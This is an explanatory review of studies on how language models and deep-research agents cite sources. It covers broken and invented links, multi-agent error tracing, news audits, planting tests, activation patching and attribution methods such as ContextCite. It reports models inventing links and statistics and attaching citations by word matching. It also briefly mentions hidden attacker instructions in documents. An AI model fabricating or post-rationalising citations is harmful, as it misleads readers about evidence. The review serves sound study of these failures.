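Some links did not work in an earlier set of systems. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the links in reports from ten systems. They call a link non-resolving if it returns an error or fails to connect. They classify a non-resolving link as stale if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, has a copy of the page, and as hallucinated if it doesn't.

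Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's links were non-resolving, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were hallucinated. The mix varied a great deal, as four of the systems show:

| System | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 13.3% | 5.2% |

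Stale links suggest that a system retrieved pages from an outdated index. GPT-4o had no stale links, so all its failed links were apparently invented. Rao and colleagues suggest that some models write links without basing them on the search results, though they can't confirm this from outside the systems. A fresher index would fix stale links but not invented ones.

The study also compares research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, with models that make a single search. It found that 10.7% of the agents' links were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% of the other models' links. Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the agents' average mostly reflects its rate. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight single-search models.

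Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but the rates could be too high because the Wayback Machine doesn't have a copy of every page. A real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as hallucinated.

In a second test, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 2,177 expert-written questions. Of 168,021 links, 8.2% did not resolve. Across fields, the rate ranged from 5.4% for business to 11.4% for theology, and it reached 17.4% for Claude's links on healthcare and medicine.

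Broken links are relatively easy to fix. When the three models could call a link-checking tool and revise their answers, the share of links that the tool confirmed as broken fell below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because sites blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. Even a perfect link checker would not have improved the Fact Check scores much, because nearly all the links in that audit already worked.

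### Tracing the mistake to an agent

Many research systems divide the work among several language-model agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assigns the work and writes the final report. Information can change each time one agent passes it to another. In an August 2026 study, Hirsch and colleagues developed a way to find where a mistake began.

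They start with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support, and compare it with everything the orchestrator received. The test looks for four kinds of error in this order:

1. Hallucination: nothing in the agent's input fully supports the sentence.
2. Uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of text that had no citation.
3. Uncited output: the supporting text had citations, but the agent's sentence has none.
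4. Insufficient citations: the sentence has citations, but not all the ones it needs.

If the orchestrator passes, the method repeats the test on the agent that wrote the supporting text. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three open-source systems that ranked highly on a public leaderboard, using 20 research questions.

| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
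|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

AI-Q and MS-Agent have low citation recall largely because they lose or misplace citations. MS-Agent's reports, for example, sometimes cite the ID numbers of its own internal notes, which are useless to a reader. Most of the affected claims did come from something the system had read. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often invented a statistic and cited a page that didn't contain it. Citation recall counts both faults as failures, although an invented statistic is much more serious than a missing link.

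The figures probably overstate the orchestrator's responsibility. The method checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error, so if a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed to the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, they found mistakes in 70.8% of the researcher's sampled sentences and 30.9% of the orchestrator's.

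Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in at most 14.9% of the samples. AI-Q's searcher also wrote summaries of all the documents a query returned, and 62.0% of those contained mistakes. This fits Onweller and colleagues' explanation that models struggle to combine many pages, though the agents also ran on different models.

The diagnosis led to two simple changes to AI-Q, each tested separately on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages in place of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without citations. Recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% in each case, and precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and 91.0% with the instruction. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

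### Audits by news organisations

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* presented the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's audit of eight AI search tools. The researchers ran 1,600 queries, according to Government Technology's *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?* In each query, they gave a tool an extract from a news article and asked it to identify details such as the headline and publisher.

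Fortune (2025) reported that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly and rarely admitted uncertainty. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, according to eWeek. TechStory reported that 154 of 200 citations from Grok 3 led to broken links, and that other links often led to copies on sites such as Yahoo News. The test measures how well a tool can trace known text to its publisher, not how often citations support claims, and a copy on Yahoo News would support a claim as well as the original.

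A much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, followed in October 2025 from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. It covers 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, including a core set of 30, as Radiodays Europe reports. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide by the EBU and BBC. Their criteria included accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

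The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports that the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. In 31%, the sources were missing, misleading or incorrect, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than those of a smaller BBC study from February 2025.

Professional journalists are well qualified to judge whether an answer misrepresents a news report. Their employers have an interest in the outcome, since people increasingly get news from assistants instead of broadcasters. EBU (2025) used the announcement to call for stricter enforcement of existing laws. The 31% figure for sourcing includes answers with no sources as well as answers with bad ones, so it can't be converted into a rate of incorrect citations.

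In April 2026, the *New York Times* published an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results. The AI start-up Oumi had tested 4,326 searches, using questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were correct when the feature ran on Gemini 2, and 91% after Google moved it to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded" rose from 37% to 56%. The Miami Herald, which carried the story, explains that an answer was ungrounded if the linked websites did not completely support it.

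With Gemini 2, 85% of answers were correct and 63% of those were fully supported, so 54% of all answers were both. With Gemini 3, 91% were correct and 44% of those were fully supported, so only 40% were both. The answers became more accurate but harder to check. Length could explain part of the change, because a longer answer contains more details that the links may not support. Google disputes the study, saying it has "serious holes".

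### Why the published rates differ

The invented answer about Lituya Bay shows how much a score can depend on the unit researchers count. The table applies several definitions from this literature to the same three sentences, treating each passage as a linked page.

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA's citation accuracy | Answers with a link: 1 of 1 | 100% |
| ALCE's citation precision | Useful citations: 3 of 4 | 75% |
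| ALCE's citation recall | Supported sentences: 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Onweller and colleagues' Fact Check | Supported pairs of sentence and page: 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Oumi's test of grounding | Fully supported answers: 0 of 1 | 0% |

Fact Check gives a low score here because a strict judge would fail both pages cited for the comparison with the Empire State Building. The judge considers each page separately, and one gives only the height of the wave while the other gives only the height of the building. The sentence about the landslide doesn't affect this score because it has no citation, but it is enough to fail the whole answer under Oumi's definition.

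How an audit counts links that fail to open can change its result as much as the choice of unit. In Rao and colleagues' second test, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, which restricts automated visits. The researchers opened a sample by hand, found that the pages existed, and counted all the Reddit links as working, which gave GPT-5.1 a non-resolving rate of 8.5%. Counting them as broken would have raised the rate to 26.7%. The researchers also left out links that returned a "forbidden" error, which made up between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's links in that test. Most of these errors came from academic publishers that block automated visitors, so counting the links as broken would penalise models for citing journals.

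The rule for judging a citation can change which model ranks first. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports precision for seven models under both ALCE's definition and a modified one. GPT-3.5 rose from 39.5% under ALCE's definition to 72.3% under the modified one, which moved it from last place to fourth. Llama-2-7B fell from first place to sixth, although its score rose from 61.6% to 70.3%.

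## How a model chooses which passage to cite

To study why a model cites one passage and not another, researchers have edited the passages to see whether the citation changes, and have altered the computation inside the model. Both kinds of experiment suggest that models often choose citations by matching words or names, which may have little to do with how they reached the answer. Audits that check whether a passage supports a claim can't explain the choice, because they judge citations after the fact.

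### The planting test

If irrelevant text enters the context and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. Wallat and colleagues treat this as a condition that any faithful citation must meet, and they built a test around it:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from one of its claims and add them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that claim.
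3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the edited passage for the same claim.

For example, Khan and Bhuyan gave a model five retrieved passages and asked it who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. Two of the passages matter here.

| | First run | After planting |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 1, from an article on Heath Ledger | States that Ledger played the Joker in the 2008 film | Unchanged |
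| Passage 4, the plot of a Batman cartoon | Batman tells Robin to keep an eye out for the Joker | The same text, followed by "Heath Ledger plays the" |
| Answer | Heath Ledger | Heath Ledger |
| Citation | Passage 1 | Passage 4 |

The planted words are not a complete sentence, and passage 1 still supported the answer. A model that compared the claim with the meaning of each passage would probably have kept citing passage 1.

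### Command R+ and the 57% figure

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents and cite them. They used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They planted words in random documents retrieved for other questions, in documents the model had marked as relevant but not cited, and in documents it had cited for something else.

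When the second answer did not repeat the original statement, the researchers discarded the case because they could no longer compare the citations. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows the rate with those cases included in the total.

| Where the words went | Tests | Statement came back | Model cited the planted document | Share of returned statements | Share of all tests |
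|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited document | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Document cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

In one case, the researchers asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. Command R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited the Nixon passage along with the two documents it had cited before the change.

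The paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is how often Command R+ cited a planted document in the variant where planting worked best. In the *Rocky* case, the two original citations may have been good. The experiment shows that the model will add a bad citation under certain conditions, but it does not measure how many bad citations the model produces when nobody has edited the passages.

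Cohere's prompt may also have encouraged citation by matching. It has the model list the relevant documents, list the ones to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write the answer again with citations. By the last step, the model has a finished answer in its context and could attach documents to it. Wallat and colleagues also found that in 522 answers, Command R+ cited fewer documents than it had just listed for citation. They take this as further reason to doubt the citations, though a model might reasonably drop a document it turned out not to need.

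The percentages are the same in the preprint that Wallat and colleagues released in December 2024 and in the version published in July 2025. The published version adds a check on whether the planted documents were really irrelevant. The researchers took the cases where Command R+ had cited a planted document and ran the question again with fewer documents. For the 273 relevant but previously uncited documents, the results were:

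| Documents in the context | Original statement came back |
|---|---|
| All the documents originally cited for it | 111 (41%) |
| One of those documents | 100 (37%) |
| The planted document alone | 57 (21%) |

Wallat and colleagues had expected almost no recoveries from planted documents and more from the genuine ones. The model may have answered from memory in some of the 57 cases, or taken the planted words as a hint. A few of the planted documents may also have contained the claim. Since the genuine documents did about twice as well, they conclude that most of the planted ones did not contain what the model needed.

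### A control without the planted words

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence and dropped any answer that broke this rule. They planted the longest sequence of four consecutive words from each claim, measured in characters. They then matched each claim to the sentence in the second answer that shared the most words with it.

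They also added a control that the original experiment lacked. A model might cite the edited passage even without the planted words, so the effect of planting is a difference between two rates:

effect = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted)

For a relevant passage that the model didn't cite, the second rate is zero by design. Khan and Bhuyan chose the passage because the model's answer from the original context did not cite it for the claim. Deleting the planted words restores that context exactly, and they had the model always write its most probable token, so it gives the same answer again.

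The control tested whether a random passage could attract a citation by itself. An uncited passage was replaced with one retrieved for a different question. Across all the models tested, the replacement was cited in 17 of 7,625 control cases, or 0.2%.

The control exposed a serious problem in the variant that plants words in a passage already cited for another claim. Suppose the first sentence of an answer cites passage 1 and the second cites passage 3. The researchers plant words from the first sentence in passage 3 and run the model again. If they count any "[3]" in the new answer, they will usually find one in the second sentence, even if the planting had no effect.

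Scored this way on Natural Questions, the model cited the planted passage in 58 of 69 cases, or 84%. Without the planted words, it cited the passage in all 69, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited. The measured effect of planting is therefore −16 percentage points, and the 84% does not measure post-rationalisation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, planting had an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points across four datasets, but only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues had looked for the citation on the same statement, so this fault does not invalidate their 55%.

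The table gives the effect of planting on the Qwen model, counting only citations attached to the matching sentence.

| Dataset | Passages from | Relevant uncited passage | 95% interval | Passage from another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.4–17.8 | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 6.2–12.0 | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 11.8–18.2 | 7.6% |
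| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 1.8–3.9 | 2.1% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one claim in seven. That is right for two of the three datasets, but the combined figure is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. They can't explain why the rate on RAGTruth is so much lower. Its passages come from ordinary web pages and its answers are longer, and either difference could affect the rate. A rate from one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave on another.

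### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Both figures come from experiments on Natural Questions in which words were planted in a relevant passage that the model had not cited. The experiments still differ too much to conclude that Qwen cites four times as carefully as Command R+.

The most important difference is probably the number of citations allowed. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement on average, so it could add the planted document and keep the others, as it did with Carl Weathers. Qwen was allowed one citation per sentence, so it had to drop its original choice to cite the planted passage.

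The studies also count different cases. Khan and Bhuyan count every test, including those where the claim didn't reappear. Counting this way lowers the 57% for Command R+ to 39%.

Wallat and colleagues also planted the exact words that the citation had been attached to, which were often the answer itself, whereas the Qwen experiment used a rule that picks the four longest words in a row, which can miss the answer. In the Command R+ experiment, the model itself had marked the uncited documents as relevant, whereas in the Qwen experiment they could be any of the five passages that a keyword search had returned.

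The two studies' results are close for random documents, at 12% and 10.8%, and differ widely only for relevant ones. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that Command R+ had narrowly left out many relevant documents, so a few extra words were enough to add them to the list.

### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to find correct answers improves its citations. They tested three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other groups had used reinforcement learning to train to search. During that training, a program rewarded the agent when its final answer matched a reference answer. All three agents started from the same Qwen model, so any difference from it should come from the additional training. The table shows how often each one followed words planted in a relevant uncited passage.

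| Dataset | Original Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was clearly better than the original model. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but only the difference on RAGTruth (three percentage points) was statistically significant. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the rewards don't depend on the citation, so an agent isn't penalized for citing the wrong passage.

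The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, which is half the starting rate of 14%. On Natural Questions, the 95% interval for Search-R1 runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so the study can't rule out that training roughly halved the rate. RAGTruth supplied more claims and so allows a firmer conclusion. Its intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.7 points for any of the agents.

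Khan and Bhuyan also disabled searching, the agents' main skill, and gave every model the same five passages so that differences in what each agent found would not affect the result. An agent trained to search repeatedly may behave unusually when it can't. Search-R1, for instance, declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The study had no version trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the extra training.

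### Activation patching

Planting shows what the model does with an edited passage, but not which part of the computation produces the citation. Van Dort and Heuss looked for that part in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta.

A model of this type processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations, which hold what the model has computed about it so far. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position.

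In activation patching, researchers run a model on two similar inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying one activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run makes the model favour "Paris" over "Rome", that activation must carry information about which landmark the prompt mentions.

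Van Dort and Heuss used questions about single facts, each with a one-sentence document. Their example pairs a question about the capital of Uganda with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". For the second run, they replaced the document with an irrelevant sentence of the same form, such as "Lima is the capital of Peru" (not one of their examples). They instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

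The model answers "Kampala" in both runs. What matters is the next token, which is an opening bracket if the model is about to cite the document and a full stop if it isn't. Before a model turns its predictions into probabilities, each possible token has a raw score called a logit. Let D be the logit of the bracket minus the logit of the full stop. The effect of copying an activation is then

score = (D after patching − D with the irrelevant document) / (D with the relevant document − D with the irrelevant document)

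If D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, a patch that raises D to 1 in the second run scores 3/6, meaning it restores half of the model's preference for citing.

Researchers can patch in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying an activation from the relevant run into the irrelevant one tests whether it is sufficient to bring the citation back, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If a citation needs both component A and component B, disrupting either one will prevent it, but restoring only one will not bring it back.

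Van Dort and Heuss found that disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring any one component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. They conclude that citing depends on many components and on several conditions holding together, rather than on any single part of the model.

### Matching the name in the question

Although the question was identical in both runs, copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. That activation must therefore carry information about the document as well as the question.

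The first layer adds information to "Uganda" in the document, and attention carries it to "Uganda" in the question. According to van Dort and Heuss, this signal indicates that the name has already appeared. Components in layers 10 to 20 combine it with other signals, and later components raise the bracket's score relative to the full stop's.

The activations at the word "Kampala" in the answer were not among the most decisive for the citation, although they should matter a great deal if the citation depended on the model having taken its answer from the document. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model may decide whether to cite through a separate process that runs alongside the one producing the answer and relies heavily on whether the names match.

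The evidence is good for name matching but weaker for the claim that the two processes are separate. The researchers did not trace how the model arrives at "Kampala", which they would need to do to find out how much the two processes overlap. The paper also reports that the late signals collect at the end of the answer, so position does play some part.

The choice of documents limits the conclusion too. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Here, the relevant document contains both the right country and the right capital, and the irrelevant one contains neither. A third document that names the country but not its capital, such as "Lake Victoria borders Uganda", would separate the two. If the model cited that sentence for Kampala, a matching country name would be enough to trigger a citation. In this experiment,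 matching names was a reasonable way to follow the instructions, because a document that named the country always gave its capital.

### Turning the citation components up and down

To confirm that they had found the right components, van Dort and Heuss scaled the components' outputs. Increasing the outputs by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with little effect on its answers. Reducing the outputs of a stricter selection of components to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents.

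When the researchers used the same setting for every question, increasing the components' outputs produced more correct citations but also slightly more incorrect ones. The components seem to control how readily the model cites, and strengthening them does not make it much better at telling good sources from bad. There is also no reason to think that strengthening them makes the document influence the answer more, so a restored citation may be correct without being faithful.

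The same components had some effect on HotpotQA, a harder task with questions that require several documents. The model rarely cited exactly the right set, and increasing the components' outputs by 20% raised its success rate from 0.1% to only 2.4% of 6,808 questions. Some of the failures were just formatting errors, as when the model wrote "from Document 1" instead of a marker.

Apart from HotpotQA, the experiments cover one fairly small model, short facts and a single document at a time. They mostly explain whether the model cites, not how it selects one passage out of several. Other superficial features also affect that selection. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) reports that models cite more accurately when the right document is in English than when it is in another language, and that the gap is widest when the document is in the middle of the context. Position could also have affected the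 planting test, since Khan and Bhuyan always put the words at the end of a passage.

### What a moved citation can show

A citation that moves to the planted passage may not be entirely wrong. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the planted words are in the passage, and that their prompt told the model to answer using only the passages. In the *Dark Knight* example, the cartoon summary mentions the Joker and then ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". A reader could guess the missing word, although nothing in the passage connects Ledger with the film. The researchers did not check by hand how many of the moved citations had such partial support.

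Four words added to a passage on an unrelated subject rarely support anything. Yet in the variant with passages from other questions, the effect on each dataset was still about half to three quarters as large as with relevant passages. Partial support is therefore unlikely to explain most of the moved citations in the main test, though some of them may be defensible.

Even a citation that is plainly wrong does not show that the answer came from memory. The model could have taken "Heath Ledger" from passage 1 in both runs and then chosen the marker by looking for matching words. The test responds to how the model chose the citation, and each method of choosing is compatible with either origin:

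| | Marker chosen by matching words | Marker chosen by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer taken from a passage** | The citation may move | The citation stays |
| **Answer written from memory** | The citation may move | The citation stays |

For the same reason, a model could write every answer from memory and still pass the planting test, as long as it then carefully picked passages that supported each answer.

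The test makes a citation weaker evidence of where an answer came from. Passage 1 also shares several words with the claim about Heath Ledger, so the model may have chosen it in the first run by matching words, as it later did with the cartoon. If so, the first citation was correct, but the model would have given it wherever the answer came from.

Abbas and colleagues test more directly where a claim comes from, by changing the fact in the passages. Wallat and colleagues had proposed a similar test but left it to later researchers, because a model that repeats its claim after the change may only have switched to another source.

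## Testing whether the answer came from the passage

Planting words in a passage tests only how a model picks its citation. To find out where the claim came from, researchers change the passages and measure the effect on the claim. Some remove text from the context, which they call ablation. Others replace a fact in the passages with a false one and ask the question again.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest ablation deletes one passage and leaves the rest. The model doesn't write a new answer. It calculates how probable its original words are without the deleted passage, and the passage's score is the fall in log-probability:

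score of passage j = log p(claim | all passages) − log p(claim | all passages except j)

Both probabilities also depend on the question and on the part of the answer before the claim. A high score means that removing passage j made the claim much less likely.

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every source. This is manageable for five passages, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues usually treat each sentence as a source, and the Wikipedia articles in one of their datasets average 166 sentences. The method can also miss sources the model used. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both can score close to zero.

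### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own method, ContextCite, removes many sources at once, at random:

1. It keeps or removes each source with equal probability.
2. The model calculates the probability p of its original claim, given only the sources that remain.
3. ContextCite converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. It repeats these steps, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. It fits a formula that predicts the log-odds from the list of sources that were present.

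For d sources, the formula is

predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vⱼ is 1 if source j was present and 0 if it was missing. The weight wⱼ is the source's influence score. ContextCite uses log-odds because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, whereas a sum of weights can take any value.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights, which sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences. It also reduces the number of runs needed, and in one example 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

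Suppose a model has written that the 1958 wave in Lituya Bay reached 524 metres. In its context, passage 1 gives the height, passage 2 describes the landslide and passage 3 describes the currents in the bay. Keeping or removing each passage gives only eight versions of the context, so a researcher can try them all. The table gives invented probabilities for the claim in three cases: the one just described, one where passage 2 also gives the height, and one where only passage 1 gives it but the model has memorized it.

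| Passages kept | Height in passage 1 only | Height in passages 1 and 2 | Height in passage 1 and in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 and 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 and 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 and 3 | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| None | 20% | 20% | 90% |

In log-odds, 90% is about 2.2 and 20% is about −1.4. If the data include all eight versions and we ignore the LASSO penalty, the weight of a passage is the average log-odds with it minus the average without it. When only passage 1 gives the height, its weight is 2.2 − (−1.4) = 3.6. When passage 2 also gives the height, the average without passage 1 rises to 0.4 because half of those versions still contain passage 2, so the weight of passage 1 falls to 1.8.

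| | Leave-one-out | ContextCite's weights for passages 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Height in passage 1 only | Removing passage 1 cuts the probability from 90% to 20% | 3.6, 0, 0 |
| Height in passages 1 and 2 | No single removal changes anything | 1.8, 1.8, 0 |
| Height in passage 1 and in memory | No single removal changes anything | 0, 0, 0 |

Leave-one-out misses both copies of the height, but ContextCite finds them because some of its random versions of the context omit both. However, it splits the credit between them, and its formula no longer fits well. With no passages at all, the formula predicts a probability of 38%, but the true figure in the example is 20%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the formula to be least reliable when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking its predictions on a few versions of the context that weren't used to fit it.

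The ContextCite paper describes two other weaknesses. Suppose an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite removes sources but leaves the first sentence of the answer in place. The age follows from that sentence, so it may appear to have no source. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. If a text introduces John and then Charlie, and a third sentence begins with "He", removing the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John.

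In tests on summarization and question answering, removing the sources that ContextCite ranked highest usually lowered the probability of the claim at least as much as removing the sources that simpler methods chose. When an attacker hid instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It is therefore good at finding text that changes what the model writes. But the main tests measure how well a method predicts the effect of removing sources, so they can't show whether removal is the right way to find where a fact came from.

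### Cheaper estimates from attention

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs for each answer. Using the model's attention weights takes less computation, because the model calculates them anyway. These weights control how much information each attention head takes from each earlier token. The obvious method is to average the weights over all the heads and add them up for each source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this worked almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

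Attention heads do different jobs, so averaging their weights mixes useful heads with irrelevant ones. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates this with a question about the shortest field goal by the American football player Neil Rackers in a game. While the model wrote about his three field goals, one head gave high weights to their distances in the match report, and two others gave high weights to unrelated words.

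Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for every head:

score of source s = Σ θₕ × (attention from the claim to s in head h), summed over all heads

To learn the coefficients θₕ, the method removes random parts of the context in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict the effects of the removals. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but is done only once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as accurate as those from many ablations.

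AT2 makes it practical to score every answer a system produces. But because it learns from ablations, it should share their difficulty with facts that have more than one source.

### When either source would have been enough

Long documents often state the same fact in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about what share of voters saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 of a report, and in another chart and sentence on page 34. A test that covers up only the first chart leaves the answer visible in the other three places.

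Yuan and colleagues found such copies for about a fifth of the questions they sampled from a benchmark of long documents, and a check by human reviewers suggests the true share is closer to a third. For a selection of facts with copies, they then gave four models six pages at a time, always including a copy. In one run they covered the place the benchmark lists as the source, and in another they covered every place where they had found the fact. The table includes only questions a model answered correctly when nothing was covered.

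| Model | Questions | Still correct with the listed source covered | Still correct with every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers survived the first test but not the second. Someone who covered only the listed source would have wrongly concluded that these answers did not depend on the document. The samples are small, and some answers survived the second test because the number was still visible in a figure or logo. But covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the loss of the fact explains most of the difference.

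When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the text-only model, the credit split much as in the Lituya Bay example. A listed source with copies scored about a third of what it would have scored without them, and all the copies together scored about the full amount.

Deleting every copy of a fact from the document shows whether the answer depended on the fact being there, but not which copy the model used. If two passages state the fact, a model that normally uses the first will give the same answers under every combination of deletions as one that normally uses the second.

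A model's memory may hold the same information as the passage, and researchers can't remove it. When the model can answer from memory, as with the capital of Germany, removing the passage may not change the answer, even if the model used the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite has this limitation. A low score shows that the model did not need the passage, but the model may still have used it.

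### Replacing the fact with a false one

Substitution makes the retrieved passages disagree with the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues look for a number, such as a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages. They replace it throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false number and ask the question again. They class the claim as coming from the passages if the model gives the false number, and from memory if it repeats the original.

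| Question | Number in the edited passages | What the model wrote | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the first Apple iPhone made? | 1967 | It was released on June 29, 1967 | Passages |
| Who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*? | 1952 | Jerry Reed, in the 1977 film | Memory |

The model took its absurd answer about the iPhone from its sources. It answered the question about the film correctly and cited three of the passages, although none of them still contained "1977".

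Abbas and colleagues exclude cases where the number also appears in the question, since the model could copy it from there. They also discard answers that give neither number, and most of those that give both. Between 19% and 24% of cases were undetermined. If those differ systematically from the rest, the rates are biased.

The test covered Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5. It used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for fairly long answers. The models received five passages for each question.

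| Model | Claims from memory | 95% interval | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 0.6–2.6% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 4.5–9.3% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 6.1–11.2% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 6.0–11.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 10.4–16.9% | 89% | 93% |
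| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 12.6–19.4% | 94% | 98% |

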